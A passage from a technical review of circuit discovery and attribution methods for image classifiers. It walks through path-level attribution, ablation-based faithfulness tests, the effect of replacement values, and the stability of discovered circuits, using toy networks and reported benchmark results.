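The same contributions can be grouped by hidden unit. For all paths through unit $j$, the parts below the unit add up to its activation $a_j$, and the parts above it add up to the gradient of the logit with respect to $a_j$:

$$a_j\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}=\sum_{p\text{ through }j}c_p(x).$$

Summing the scores of all paths through a connection gives its edge score, $a_iw_{ij}\,\partial S/\partial z_j$, where $z_j$ is the input to unit $j$ before its ReLU. Summing only the paths that start at a given pixel and pass through a given channel gives that pixel's value in the channel's heat map, as in concept relevance propagation with the basic rule. A single backward pass computes all these sums without listing the paths, which can number in the billions even in a small network.

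Cross-Layer Attribution uses only the part of each path from one layer to the next, so its scores do not include the part from the later layer to the logit.

In a network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the logit. The gradient is then the same at every point on the straight line from an all-zero image to the photograph, so gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this and use it to save computation: each image needs one gradient calculation instead of the usual 20 to 300 or so for integrated gradients. They tested networks without biases in two applications and describe the effect on accuracy as surprisingly minor.

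### What each grouping conceals

Take a network with two pixels, two hidden units and the output

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1).$$

Let $h$ be the unit that adds the pixels and $k$ the unit that copies pixel 1. At $x=(1,1)$, $h=2$ and $k=1$, so $y=1$. The table lists the contribution of each path.

| | Through $h$ | Through $k$ | Pixel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
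| Pixel 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit score | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Pixel 1 gets a score of zero because the two active paths that start there cancel. The heat map is correct about the output, because as long as both pixels are positive, $y=x_2$ and changing pixel 1 has no effect. But it doesn't show that the network processes pixel 1 twice and subtracts one result from the other. The unit scores do show this, and ablating $k$ confirms it by raising $y$ from 1 to 2.

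Two networks can also have identical heat maps but different parts. At $(1,1)$, both

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$$

output 2 and give each pixel a score of 1. The circuit of $f$ has two units with a score of 1 each, and the circuit of $g$ has one unit with a score of 2. The difference matters for other images. At $(1,-1)$, $f$ outputs 1 because its units handle the pixels separately, while $g$ outputs 0 because the pixels cancel before the ReLU. Negative inputs are normal in practice, since many networks subtract an average colour from every pixel first.

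Unit scores lose information too. Like $g$, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$ has a single unit with a score of 2 at $(1,1)$, but its heat map gives pixel 1 a score of 2 and pixel 2 a score of 0.

On images without negative values, $f$ and $g$ are the same function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, treats it as an advantage that such networks always receive the same heat map, a property it calls implementation invariance. A circuit score cannot have this property, because its purpose is to describe how a particular network computes the function. (The paper also calls integrated gradients a "path method", but its paths lead from one image to another, not through the layers of a network.)

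### Biases

Most networks do have biases, and each bias starts paths of its own at the unit to which it belongs. The logit is then

$$S(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}+\sum_j b_j\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j},$$

where the second sum runs over all biases in the network. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses both sums and so gives scores to units as well as pixels. In VGG-16, no single layer's bias terms outlined the object satisfactorily, but the combination of all layers with the pixel scores did. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) adds that the bias part stays constant around an image and changes only where the image crosses into another linear region of the network.

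The saturation example from earlier, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, has one bias inside the ReLU and another at the output. At $x=2$ the hidden unit is off, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output bias and the pixel's score is zero. At $x=0.5$ the output and the pixel's score are both 0.5, but the hidden unit has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of −1, so its score is −0.5. The pixel raises the output by reducing the activation of a unit that lowers the output. With biases, the pixel scores and the unit scores no longer have to add up to the same total, and a pixel's score can have the opposite sign from the score of the only unit it feeds into.

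### Heat maps from selected paths

Since a heat map is a sum over paths, leaving some paths out produces a different heat map. Lim and colleagues choose the paths from the top layer downwards. In each layer they keep only units whose contribution favours the target class over the others, up to a fixed number. For a photograph of a fox, one set of paths highlighted the eyes and another the ears. When the network misclassified a mantis as a prison, the paths for "prison" led to parts of the background that resembled bars.

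On a VGG-16 adapted to ten ImageNet classes, these maps had the best insertion score of seven methods, 0.936 against 0.928 for the runner-up. Their deletion score of 0.179 was slightly worse than those of integrated gradients (0.176) and a variant that uses blurred images (0.168). Lim and colleagues argue that a map of all the paths is hard to interpret because it combines evidence for and against a class. But leaving out the opposing evidence can misrepresent the network. In the example with $h$ and $k$, dropping $k$ would give each pixel a score of 1, although pixel 1 has no effect on the output, and the scores would add up to 2, although the output is 1.

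#### Critical pathways

The choice of paths matters even more when pruning selects them. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* reports that pruning can preserve the output by using units that were off in the original network. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)$ with $u=1$ and $v=2$. In the original network it outputs 0, so no path through it contributes anything. If pruning removes $v$, the unit outputs 1 and can help restore the network's response.

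To show how severe this problem can be, the researchers wrote a greedy algorithm that always removes the active unit with the lowest score and never removes inactive units. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the units, of which about 69% had originally been inactive. This algorithm is designed to find bad solutions, but an existing method that learns a gate for each unit also selected inactive units. When the gates started fully open, about 8% of the units it selected had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the selection drifted further from the active units.

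The alternative is to select units by their contribution to the output. The researchers measured contribution using either the size of activation times gradient or integrated gradients applied to the activations. Both measures give an inactive unit a score of zero. The researchers then searched for an image that maximised the response of the network restricted to 2% of its units. For a photograph of figs, this image contained figs when they had selected the units by contribution, but it looked like noise for most of the pruned pathways.

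The pathway gradient turns such a selection into a heat map. It holds every unit outside the pathway at its value for the photograph, so no gradient passes through those units. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the weight products over the active paths from that pixel that stay within the pathway. Because all of the pathway's units are active, the restricted network is linear in some region around the photograph, and its gradient is constant there.

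The table compares the resulting maps with those from other methods. All values are areas under a curve, and lower is better. The columns for CIFAR-10 and for Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, show accuracy after removing the highest-scoring pixels and retraining the network (ROAR). The ImageNet column shows how much the output changes when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap | ImageNet |
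|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
| Gradient times input | 0.723 | 0.242 | 0.043 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient, units by activation times gradient | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient, units by integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |

Scoring the units first worked clearly better than scoring the pixels directly. The researchers suggest this is because neighbouring pixels are correlated, so removing one pixel from an object hardly matters, whereas a unit responds to a whole group of pixels. The pathway gradient also passed the test with randomised weights. It did about as well as Grad-CAM, which doesn't require selecting units but produces much coarser maps.

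The researchers treat the quality of the heat maps as confirmation that they found the right pathways. This is indirect evidence, because they tested the maps by removing pixels and did not remove the pathway or run it alone.

### Complete Path Contribution

Activation times gradient gives one number per unit, so it cannot show whether an active unit with a low score has weak paths or strong paths that cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score each path separately. They start from integrated gradients and expand the gradient by the chain rule. For a path that starts at pixel $i_0$ and continues through units $i_1,\dots,i_L$, where $i_L$ is the output,

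$$C_p=(x_{i_0}-\bar x_{i_0})\int_0^1\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\partial a_{i_l}}{\partial a_{i_{l-1}}}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $\bar x$ is the baseline image, $a_{i_0}$ is the pixel value, and the derivatives are evaluated at the blended image $\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)$. If a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is all zeros, every blended image activates the same units, so $C_p$ reduces to $c_p$.

The scores of all the paths add up to $S(x)-S(\bar x)$, with or without biases. Adding up the scores of the paths from one pixel gives the pixel's integrated gradients score, and adding up those through one unit gives the unit's neuron conductance, an existing score. Liu and colleagues call this property hierarchical completeness, because the scores add up exactly at every level, from single paths to the whole network. They acknowledge that their formula is equivalent to influence paths, an earlier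 method from research on language models.

When scores are measured against a baseline, a unit can matter even if it is off for the photograph. In the saturation example with $x=2$ and $\bar x=0$, the hidden unit goes from 1 at the baseline to 0 for the photograph. The rule for critical pathways would exclude this unit because it is off for the photograph. Complete Path Contribution gives the unit's only path a score of 1, the whole change in the output, because switching the unit off causes that change.

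#### Searching for the strongest paths

A network with 12 hidden layers of 128 units and 784 input pixels has about $1.5\times10^{28}$ paths, so no program can check them all. Liu and colleagues extend partial paths one layer at a time. For each partial path, they calculate an upper limit on the size of any completion's contribution, and they always extend the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path scores at least as high as every remaining limit, no unexplored path can score higher.

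The search found the 100,000 strongest of the network's $1.5\times10^{28}$ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop, but it has no guaranteed running time, and memory use reached 80 GB. The experiments used small fully connected networks. Liu and colleagues estimate that for GPT-2 small, a single table of derivatives between two layers would take 2.5 TB.

#### Cancellation in a digit classifier

The main example is a network with three hidden layers of 128 units that recognises handwritten digits. One unit in the first hidden layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3, because the positive and negative contributions along its 16,384 paths to that logit nearly cancelled. The positive and negative totals were each about as large as in cases where the unit strongly raised or lowered another logit. They changed little when the team replaced the black baseline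 with a grey, white or average image.

To see how common this cancellation is, they compared the sum of the absolute contributions with the absolute value of their sum for every unit in that layer. The ratio was roughly three times as large for paths as for the unit's connections to the next layer, and networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same distribution. Some increase is inevitable because each connection's score is already a sum of paths, which hides any cancellation among them. The experiment therefore only shows how much cancellation there is.

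Liu and colleagues also found that less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the connections in a layer and almost 10% of its units. They conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths. This is true as a fraction, but the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, whereas 10% of the units in a layer is 13. A circuit described in units would therefore be easier for a person to read.

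#### Attention heads and a model of the retina

In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the team divided the paths by whether, in each of blocks 3 and 9, they passed through an attention head or bypassed the heads through the residual stream. For 50 photographs of pill bottles, the paths with a head in one block and the residual stream in the other contributed most. Paths through a head in both blocks contributed little overall, but their positive and negative contributions partly cancelled.

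The method also worked on a three-layer convolutional network that predicts the activity of cells in a mouse's retina. The network has 16 channels in each of its two hidden layers, so it has 256 paths at the level of channels. Across 36 cells, the absolute contributions of these paths added up to a median of 6.2 times the net output. For one cell, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones, which the channel scores alone could not show. These results describe the model, whose predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses, partly because the recordings were noisy.

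### From a minimal image to a circuit

*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) connects pixels and circuits in the opposite direction. It first finds a small part of the image, then identifies the channels that respond to it. For each photograph, a small network is trained to produce a mask that keeps some pixels and turns the rest black. The training rewards masks that preserve the activations, the predicted class and the other class probabilities. It penalises large or scattered masks and requires the prediction to hold when random noise replaces the black area.

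The masked image then goes through the classifier. In each layer, the method keeps the channels with the highest energy $E_s$, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The score of a connection from channel $s$ to channel $d$ is

$$w_{s\to d}=\lVert W_{d,s}\rVert_1\,E_s ,$$

where $\lVert W_{d,s}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel between them. Suhail and colleagues also describe a version that uses gradients.

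Unlike a path contribution, the basic score ignores signs and everything above the upper channel. In the example with $h$ and $k$, the connections to the output would score 2 and 1, which does not show that $k$ lowers the output. A strong connection to a channel that has no effect on the class would also score highly.

For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss dog breed, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and ResNet-18's confidence in the breed rose from 0.26 to 0.53. Suhail and colleagues attribute the increase to the removal of irrelevant background. But the mask was meant to reproduce the network's original response, and doubling the confidence changes that response. The circuit may therefore describe how ResNet-18 processes a mostly black image rather than the original photograph. The size of the mask also depends on the weight of the penalty on area, which ranged from 5.3 to 80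 across five comparisons with Grad-CAM.

The masks can still help explain errors. For example, when a network classified a decorated toilet seat as a paintbrush, the mask kept mainly the printed decoration. Suhail and colleagues claim that the circuits are sufficient for the prediction, but they report no experiment in which they ablate a circuit or run it alone.

### Attention, large interventions and averages

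Ancona and colleagues restrict the sum over paths to networks without multiplicative units, but attention multiplies how strongly one position draws on another by the information it receives from that position, and both depend on the image. For example, when $y=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output is 1. Integrated gradients give each factor ½. Hesse and colleagues prove more generally that if scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^k$, integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros equal gradient times input divided by $k$.

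Real attention also includes a softmax, so no fixed divisor corrects the scores. Relevance patching addresses this by treating the attention weights as constants. This makes the head linear again, but its score leaves out the paths through which the image affects the attention weights. Complete Path Contribution includes those paths, and its scores still add up to the change in the output, but it requires many backward passes. Liu and colleagues used 512 steps for the vision transformer.

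A large intervention can also make a unit's score differ from the effect of removing it. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, removing a hidden unit changed the output by exactly its score because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)$ with $u=3$ and $v=1$, the score of $u$ is 3, but removing $u$ lowers the output by only 2, from 2 to 0. Removing $u$ switches off the final ReLU, which also blocks the path through $v$. Edge attribution patching fails in the same way when the clean and corrupted activations differ enough to switch units on or off.

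When paths interact, even the true effect of removing one depends on what else has been removed. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with $d=a+b-ab$, where a hidden unit $c$ computes the product $ab$. The table shows the case $a=b=1$, where $d=1$.

| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of keeping it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a\to d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b\to d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a\to c\to d$ | −½ | −1 | 0 |
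| $b\to c\to d$ | −½ | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only the contributions add up to the output. Here they equal the Shapley values, which are each path's average effect over all combinations of the other paths, but this does not hold for networks in general. In the digit classifier, the contributions still predicted the effects of large interventions well. When the team patched all the positive or all the negative paths of their example unit at once with activations from a black image, the change in the output was close to the sum of the paths' scores for every combination of digit and logit.

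A sum over paths remains a sum after averaging over images, but averages of separate connections do not show whether a complete path was ever active on a single image. Suppose unit $A$ activates unit $B$ on half of the images, and $B$ activates unit $C$ only on the other half, where $A$ is off and something else activates $B$. Both connections have positive average scores, so a method that joins them, as Cross-Layer Attribution might, would return the chain $A\to B\to C$ although no image activates all three units.

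Averages can also hide contributions whose sign varies between images. In ViT-B/16, some patterns of contributions from pairs of heads raised the logit for "pill bottle" on some photographs of pill bottles and lowered it on others. Heat maps are even less suited to averaging, because a car's wheels are in a different place in every photograph, while the unit that responds to wheels stays the same.

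## Testing whether a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour

Attribution scores estimate how much a unit or path contributes to an output. To test whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour, researchers alter the network and measure the result. They can run the circuit alone, remove it, compare it with random circuits of equal size, and measure the effect on other classes. Few papers include all four tests, and the results depend on what researchers replace the removed parts with.

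### Running a circuit alone and removing it

Running a circuit alone tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Two small invented networks show how the results can differ. Both give a photograph of a car a score of 1. Ablating a unit means setting it to zero.

In one network, a wheel unit and a window unit each output 1, and the score is $\min(1,\text{wheel}+\text{window})$. In the other, the wheel unit activates a car unit, whose output is the score.

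| Network | Circuit | Score with the circuit alone | Score without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | Wheel unit | 1 | 1 |
| Two routes | Wheel and window units | 1 | 0 |
| Chain | Wheel unit | 0 | 0 |
| Chain | Wheel and car units | 1 | 0 |

When there are two routes, the wheel unit is sufficient but not necessary, because the window unit can produce the full score without it. In the chain, the wheel unit is necessary but not sufficient, because its signal must pass through the car unit. The car unit is not sufficient either, because nothing activates it when the wheel unit is off.

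This kind of redundancy may be common. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search for the same class, they found partly different circuits, and they suspect that several overlapping circuits can perform the same function.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies Hanna and colleagues' rescaling to both tests, so the fully ablated network scores 0 and the intact one scores 1. It calls the score of the circuit alone "faithfulness" and the score after removing the circuit "completeness", so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The wheel unit in the network with two routes would score 1 on both. The whole network, treated as a circuit, would get a perfect result, so the scores are informative only for small circuits.

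A circuit can score 1 without being faithful in the strict sense. The scores use averages, so outputs above the model's on half of the images can offset outputs below the model's on the other half.

Researchers can run each test in two directions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the four combinations for language models. In terms of photographs, they are:

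| Input | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Put corrupted values into the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Clean | Put corrupted values everywhere else | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Put clean values into the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Put clean values everywhere else | The behaviour stays absent |

The second and third rows both test sufficiency, but in different ways. If a researcher restores a unit's clean activation in a corrupted run, every later unit that takes input from it receives the clean signal, including through connections outside the circuit. The third test can therefore attribute effects to a circuit that depend on connections outside it.

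### Random circuits and other classes

Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so a drop in performance means little without a random circuit for comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build such a control into their definition of necessity:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without a random set}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}} .$$

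They draw the random set from outside the circuit and match it to the circuit in the number and type of components, since an MLP block usually does more than a single attention head. They also measure accuracy on examples not used in the search.

The formula gives a necessity of about 0.2 for a standard vision transformer, 0.5 for Swin and 0.6 for CLIP when applied to the accuracies that Kwon and colleagues measured for their Granular Concept Circuits.

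A circuit can beat a random set and still have no special connection to its class, because the network may need its components for every class. To test this, Li and Subramani calculate a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit minus the average accuracy it loses when they remove the circuits of other tasks.

Across five language models and six tasks, the average gap was only 0.7 percentage points for circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks found with EAP-IG, and 5.4 points with relevance patching. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits of single MLP neurons were much more specific.

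Vision researchers have used tests of this kind less often. Rajaram and colleagues ran one on CatFish, where removing a circuit lowered accuracy on classes with the concept but not on the others. In the closest test by Żukowska and colleagues, merged circuits could tell photographs of two classes apart. The researchers compared these circuits with random ones of similar size on pairs of the ten Imagenette classes. However, telling two classes apart is much easier than rejecting the other 999, and the test does not show how removing the zebra circuit affects recognition of French horns. Their circuits also treat each MLP block as one component, so they could have the same lack of specificity that Li and Subramani found.

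### What replaces the missing activations

Every test needs a value to replace that of each removed unit, because the network cannot run with the value missing. The usual choices are zero, the unit's average over many inputs, and its value on a corrupted or otherwise different input. Some researchers add random noise instead.

Suppose a car score is

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(w+g+r-4),$$

where $w$ is a wheel unit, $g$ is a general unit that outputs 4 on nearly every photograph, and $r$ is a road unit. On one photograph of a car, $w=3$, $g=4$ and $r=2$, so the score is 5. The proposed circuit consists of the wheel unit alone. The average outputs of the wheel and road units are 0.5 each. When software replaces the car with plausible background, the wheel unit drops to 0 and the other two stay the same.

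| Replacement | Score with only the circuit intact | Score with everything replaced | Rescaled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Averages | 3.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Values from the inpainted photograph | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The same circuit fails completely, does moderately well or gets a perfect result, depending on the values that replace the units outside it. With zeros, it fails because the score loses the general unit's constant 4, which it depends on even though the constant carries no information about cars. Averages keep this constant but remove the road's contribution in this photograph. Values from the inpainted photograph keep both, so the circuit only has to supply the car's contribution.

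Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation. Replacing activations with averages or values from other inputs removes what varies across those inputs and keeps what is constant. It also keeps the network closer to its normal activations than using zeros or noise does. Besides the replacement value, Miller and colleagues list five choices, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections. Seven earlier papers had each used a different combination. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 consisted of connections, but its discoverers tested it by ablating whole attention heads.

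Later work on language models confirms that the differences can be large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 when averages were used as replacements, while using zeros caused a near-total collapse in the larger models. In those models, replacing whole components with zeros left 35–90% accuracy, but replacing individual connections with zeros left at most 0.5%.

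The choice of replacement also affects which units look important. Gong and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by the damage from removing each one alone. A backup head ranked above another head 60% of the time when removed heads were replaced with zeros, and 75% of the time when they were replaced with averages. Their own two-step measure depended much less on the replacement, with results between 94% and 97% across four kinds.

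Sometimes the choice of replacement value doesn't affect the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies language models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Replacing the outputs of a group of attention heads made the model give ordinary sums again in 100% of cases, whether the replacement was zero, an average or the value from an ordinary addition problem. A result that holds with all three replacements is much stronger evidence than a high score with one.

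Vision papers use different replacements, which makes their scores hard to compare. Kwon and colleagues use zeros, and Żukowska and colleagues use inpainted photographs. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, takes the values from a random prompt with a different answer. Inpainted photographs make the test easier to pass because they leave the background in place. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models. In early experiments, it was easier to find circuits that scored well with values from other inputs than with averages, but those circuits were less complete.

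### Circuits that are more accurate than the model

The output measure can mislead as well. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani and colleagues searched for circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101. They scored the 3,840 channels at the outputs of four blocks by relevance to the class and kept the same fraction of top-scoring channels in each block. They then set the rest to zero and measured accuracy on photographs of the circuit's own class.

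The table shows the average accuracy of these ordinary circuits before certification. For each dataset, Anani and colleagues report the circuit size with the highest accuracy.

| Test photographs | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Share of channels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 70% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 70% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 40% |
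| ImageNet-A (selected to fool classifiers) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 40% |

Anani and colleagues interpret the circuits' high accuracy as sufficiency. The circuits do preserve the correct answer on many photographs, but they do not reproduce the model's behaviour. On ImageNet-A, their accuracy is 53 percentage points higher than the model's, so the two must give different answers on at least 53% of the photographs, averaged over the classes. A faithful circuit would make the same mistakes as the model, so its accuracy would also be about 0.07.

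Accuracy on a single class also cannot show whether a circuit favours that class regardless of the image. A network that always predicted "crocodile" would score 1.0 on photographs of crocodiles, however difficult. Anani and colleagues do not report how a circuit performs on photographs of other classes.

Zeroing channels could push a circuit in this direction. Suppose the crocodile logit is the sum of a scales channel and a teeth channel, and the lizard logit is the sum of the scales channel and a crest channel. The crocodile circuit keeps the scales and teeth channels and sets the crest channel to zero.

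| Photograph | Scales | Teeth | Crest | Crocodile logit | Lizard logit, full model | Lizard logit, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult crocodile | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Lizard | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The full model misclassifies the crocodile as a lizard, and the circuit corrects this error. But the circuit also misclassifies the lizard as a crocodile, because it has lost the evidence for lizards. Its crocodile logit is the same as the full model's, so it is no better at recognising crocodiles.

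The results on ImageNet-O are even harder to interpret. This dataset contains objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, yet the results table lists an accuracy of 0.81 for the full model and 0.93 for ordinary circuits. Anani and colleagues do not explain which answer counts as correct. If the correct answer is the circuit's own class, a higher accuracy means that the circuit more often misclassifies objects as that class.

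#### Harmful channels or missing alternatives

Anani and colleagues explain the gains differently. They argue that channels whose membership in a circuit changes with the choice of example images are "not only unnecessary but harmful". For the digital watch, the channels that certification removed responded mainly to hands and wrists, and the smaller circuit was 26% more accurate than the ordinary one. On this reading, the full network relies on things that merely accompany the object, and a circuit without the channels that respond to them recognises the object more reliably in new settings.

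The AlexNet circuits of Andrade and colleagues scored higher than the full network on substitution accuracy, which penalises false alarms, so pruning can improve how well a network distinguishes a class from the rest. However, that test changes only one logit, whereas setting channels to zero in ResNet-101 changes all 1,000, including those of the competing classes.

The paper's account of circuit size fits both explanations. Accuracy rises and then falls as a circuit grows, which Anani and colleagues attribute to "competing or spurious features". Spurious features may do harm, but a classifier needs competing features to reject a wrong answer. The comparison of scoring rules also fits both explanations. On ImageNet-A, ordinary circuits reached 0.60 when the team selected channels by relevance, but only 0.20 by activation. Relevance may be better at finding the features of a crocodile, or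 better at leaving out the features of everything else.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a related effect in language models. A comparison set of attention heads often gave the highest accuracy when every other head was set to zero, but removing this set from the intact model did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper names redundancy and the removal of interfering heads as possible reasons.

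The ImageNet figures are weaker still because Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on the same 50 photographs per class that they had used to find them. ImageNet-C is not an independent test either, because its photographs are blurred versions of ImageNet's validation photographs, the set from which those 50 came. OOD-CV and ImageNet-A use different photographs, but the reported circuit size is again the one that worked best on the test photographs.

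#### The criterion in Vi-CD

Żukowska and colleagues require that the model's performance exceed the circuit's by no more than a small tolerance, so a circuit that outperforms the model always passes. For example, if the model is right on 80% of the photographs and the circuit on 95%, the difference is −0.15, which is within any tolerance. By this test, a circuit that always answered "zebra" would count as a faithful zebra circuit.

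The test uses only photographs that the model classifies correctly, so the model's accuracy is 100% and no circuit can exceed it. On these photographs, the circuit's accuracy is also the share of cases in which it agrees with the model. But the test can't show whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors, and a circuit that always answered "zebra" would still get a perfect score on zebra photographs. The replacement values may also favour the target class. If the zebra's outline gives some support to "horse" through connections outside the circuit, inpainting removes that support.

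### Measurements that would settle the question

Several measurements could show whether such circuits recognise their class better or only favour it:

- Run each circuit on photographs of every class and count how often it wrongly gives its own class as the answer. In the example above, this would expose the lizard. With substitution accuracy, a network that always answered "crocodile" would score $1-1=0$.
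- Compare the circuit's answer with the model's on each photograph, including those that the model gets wrong. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their class probabilities would also reveal differences when the top answer is the same.
- Run random circuits with the same number of channels in each block. If their accuracy on the target class also rises, the cause is not the particular channels in the circuit.
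- Repeat the tests with averages instead of zeros, on photographs that played no part in finding the circuit or choosing its size.

A researcher could test the claim about harmful channels more directly by switching off only the channels in ResNet-101 that supposedly harm the recognition of digital watches, then measuring accuracy on all 1,000 classes. If the network then recognised more digital watches without labelling other objects as watches, the channels were harmful to that class. If it began to label bracelets and wall clocks as digital watches, the channels had been supplying evidence for those other classes.

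## Stability, uniqueness and formal guarantees

Repeating the search for a network's zebra circuit with new zebra photographs usually returns a somewhat different circuit. The difference may come from noise, or the network may contain several circuits that do the same job. Formal guarantees can rule out some kinds of variation, but a circuit with such a guarantee can still misrepresent the network.

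### Repeating the search

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time with a different set of 128 photographs. Circuits for the same class had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8. If two circuits have 200 connections each, an overlap of 0.7 means they share about 165. Two random selections of 200 from Vi-CD's 2,041 connections would share about 20, an overlap of 0.05.

Across the ten Imagenette classes, 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class (presumably counting only connections found at least once). Connections from attention heads were the least stable, and most of those leading to later attention or MLP blocks appeared in fewer than half of the runs.

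Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the network. A sequential search keeps only one of two interchangeable connections, and small differences between the photographs can decide which one. They therefore suggest that discovery produces a distribution over plausible circuits rather than a single true one. They also mention that small random differences during the search can add up and cause variation.

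The overlap alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a network has no redundancy, but 150 connections are clearly important and another 100 are so close to the cut-off that each gets into the circuit half of the time. Two runs then share about 175 of the roughly 225 connections that appear in either, an overlap of 0.78. With 100 clearly important and 200 borderline connections, the overlap is 0.6.

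The circuits overlapped steadily more as the number of photographs per search increased from 8 to 128, so much of the variation comes from the choice of photographs. The network may still contain redundant routes, because a search with enough data might find the same one of two equivalent routes every time. Running only the connections common to all 20 circuits would be more informative. If those connections are enough to produce the behaviour, the network does not need the ones that vary.

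### Noise in the scores

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem of estimating averages from a sample. Let $S(e,x,\tilde x)$ be the effect of patching component $e$ on a clean input $x$ with its value from the corrupted input $\tilde x$. The quantity of interest is the average over all inputs that show the behaviour,

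$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\,S(e,x,\tilde x),$$

but a search only has the average over its own dataset, to which it then applies a cut-off.

Suppose a connection's effect has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across all zebra photographs. A search with a cut-off of 0.05 should remove the connection. But the average over 128 photographs has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{128}\approx0.018$, so about 29% of searches would wrongly keep it. With 2,000 photographs, about 1% would.

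Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and two versions of the larger Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. They repeated the whole search on 100 datasets drawn from the original with replacement. They also reworded the prompts, changed the corruption, and varied settings such as whether to combine scores by mean or median.

One study found that in GPT-2 small, even exact patching effects varied widely between inputs of the same kind, and the estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) added further error. All the methods tested produced very different circuits under nearly every kind of change. More data can reduce the variation that comes from sampling, but not the variation that comes from choices of method. The study recommends that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuits change.

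The study did not include vision networks, but the problem could be at least as serious in them, because photographs of one class probably vary more than sentences built from one template.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network contains only one circuit that meets the usual criteria. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each of its circuits as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

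Each circuit also had many interpretations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If values above 0.3 count as "on", the unit acts as an OR gate. If only values above 0.7 do, it acts as an AND gate. Méloux and colleagues listed every assignment of logic gates to a circuit's units that fit the activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

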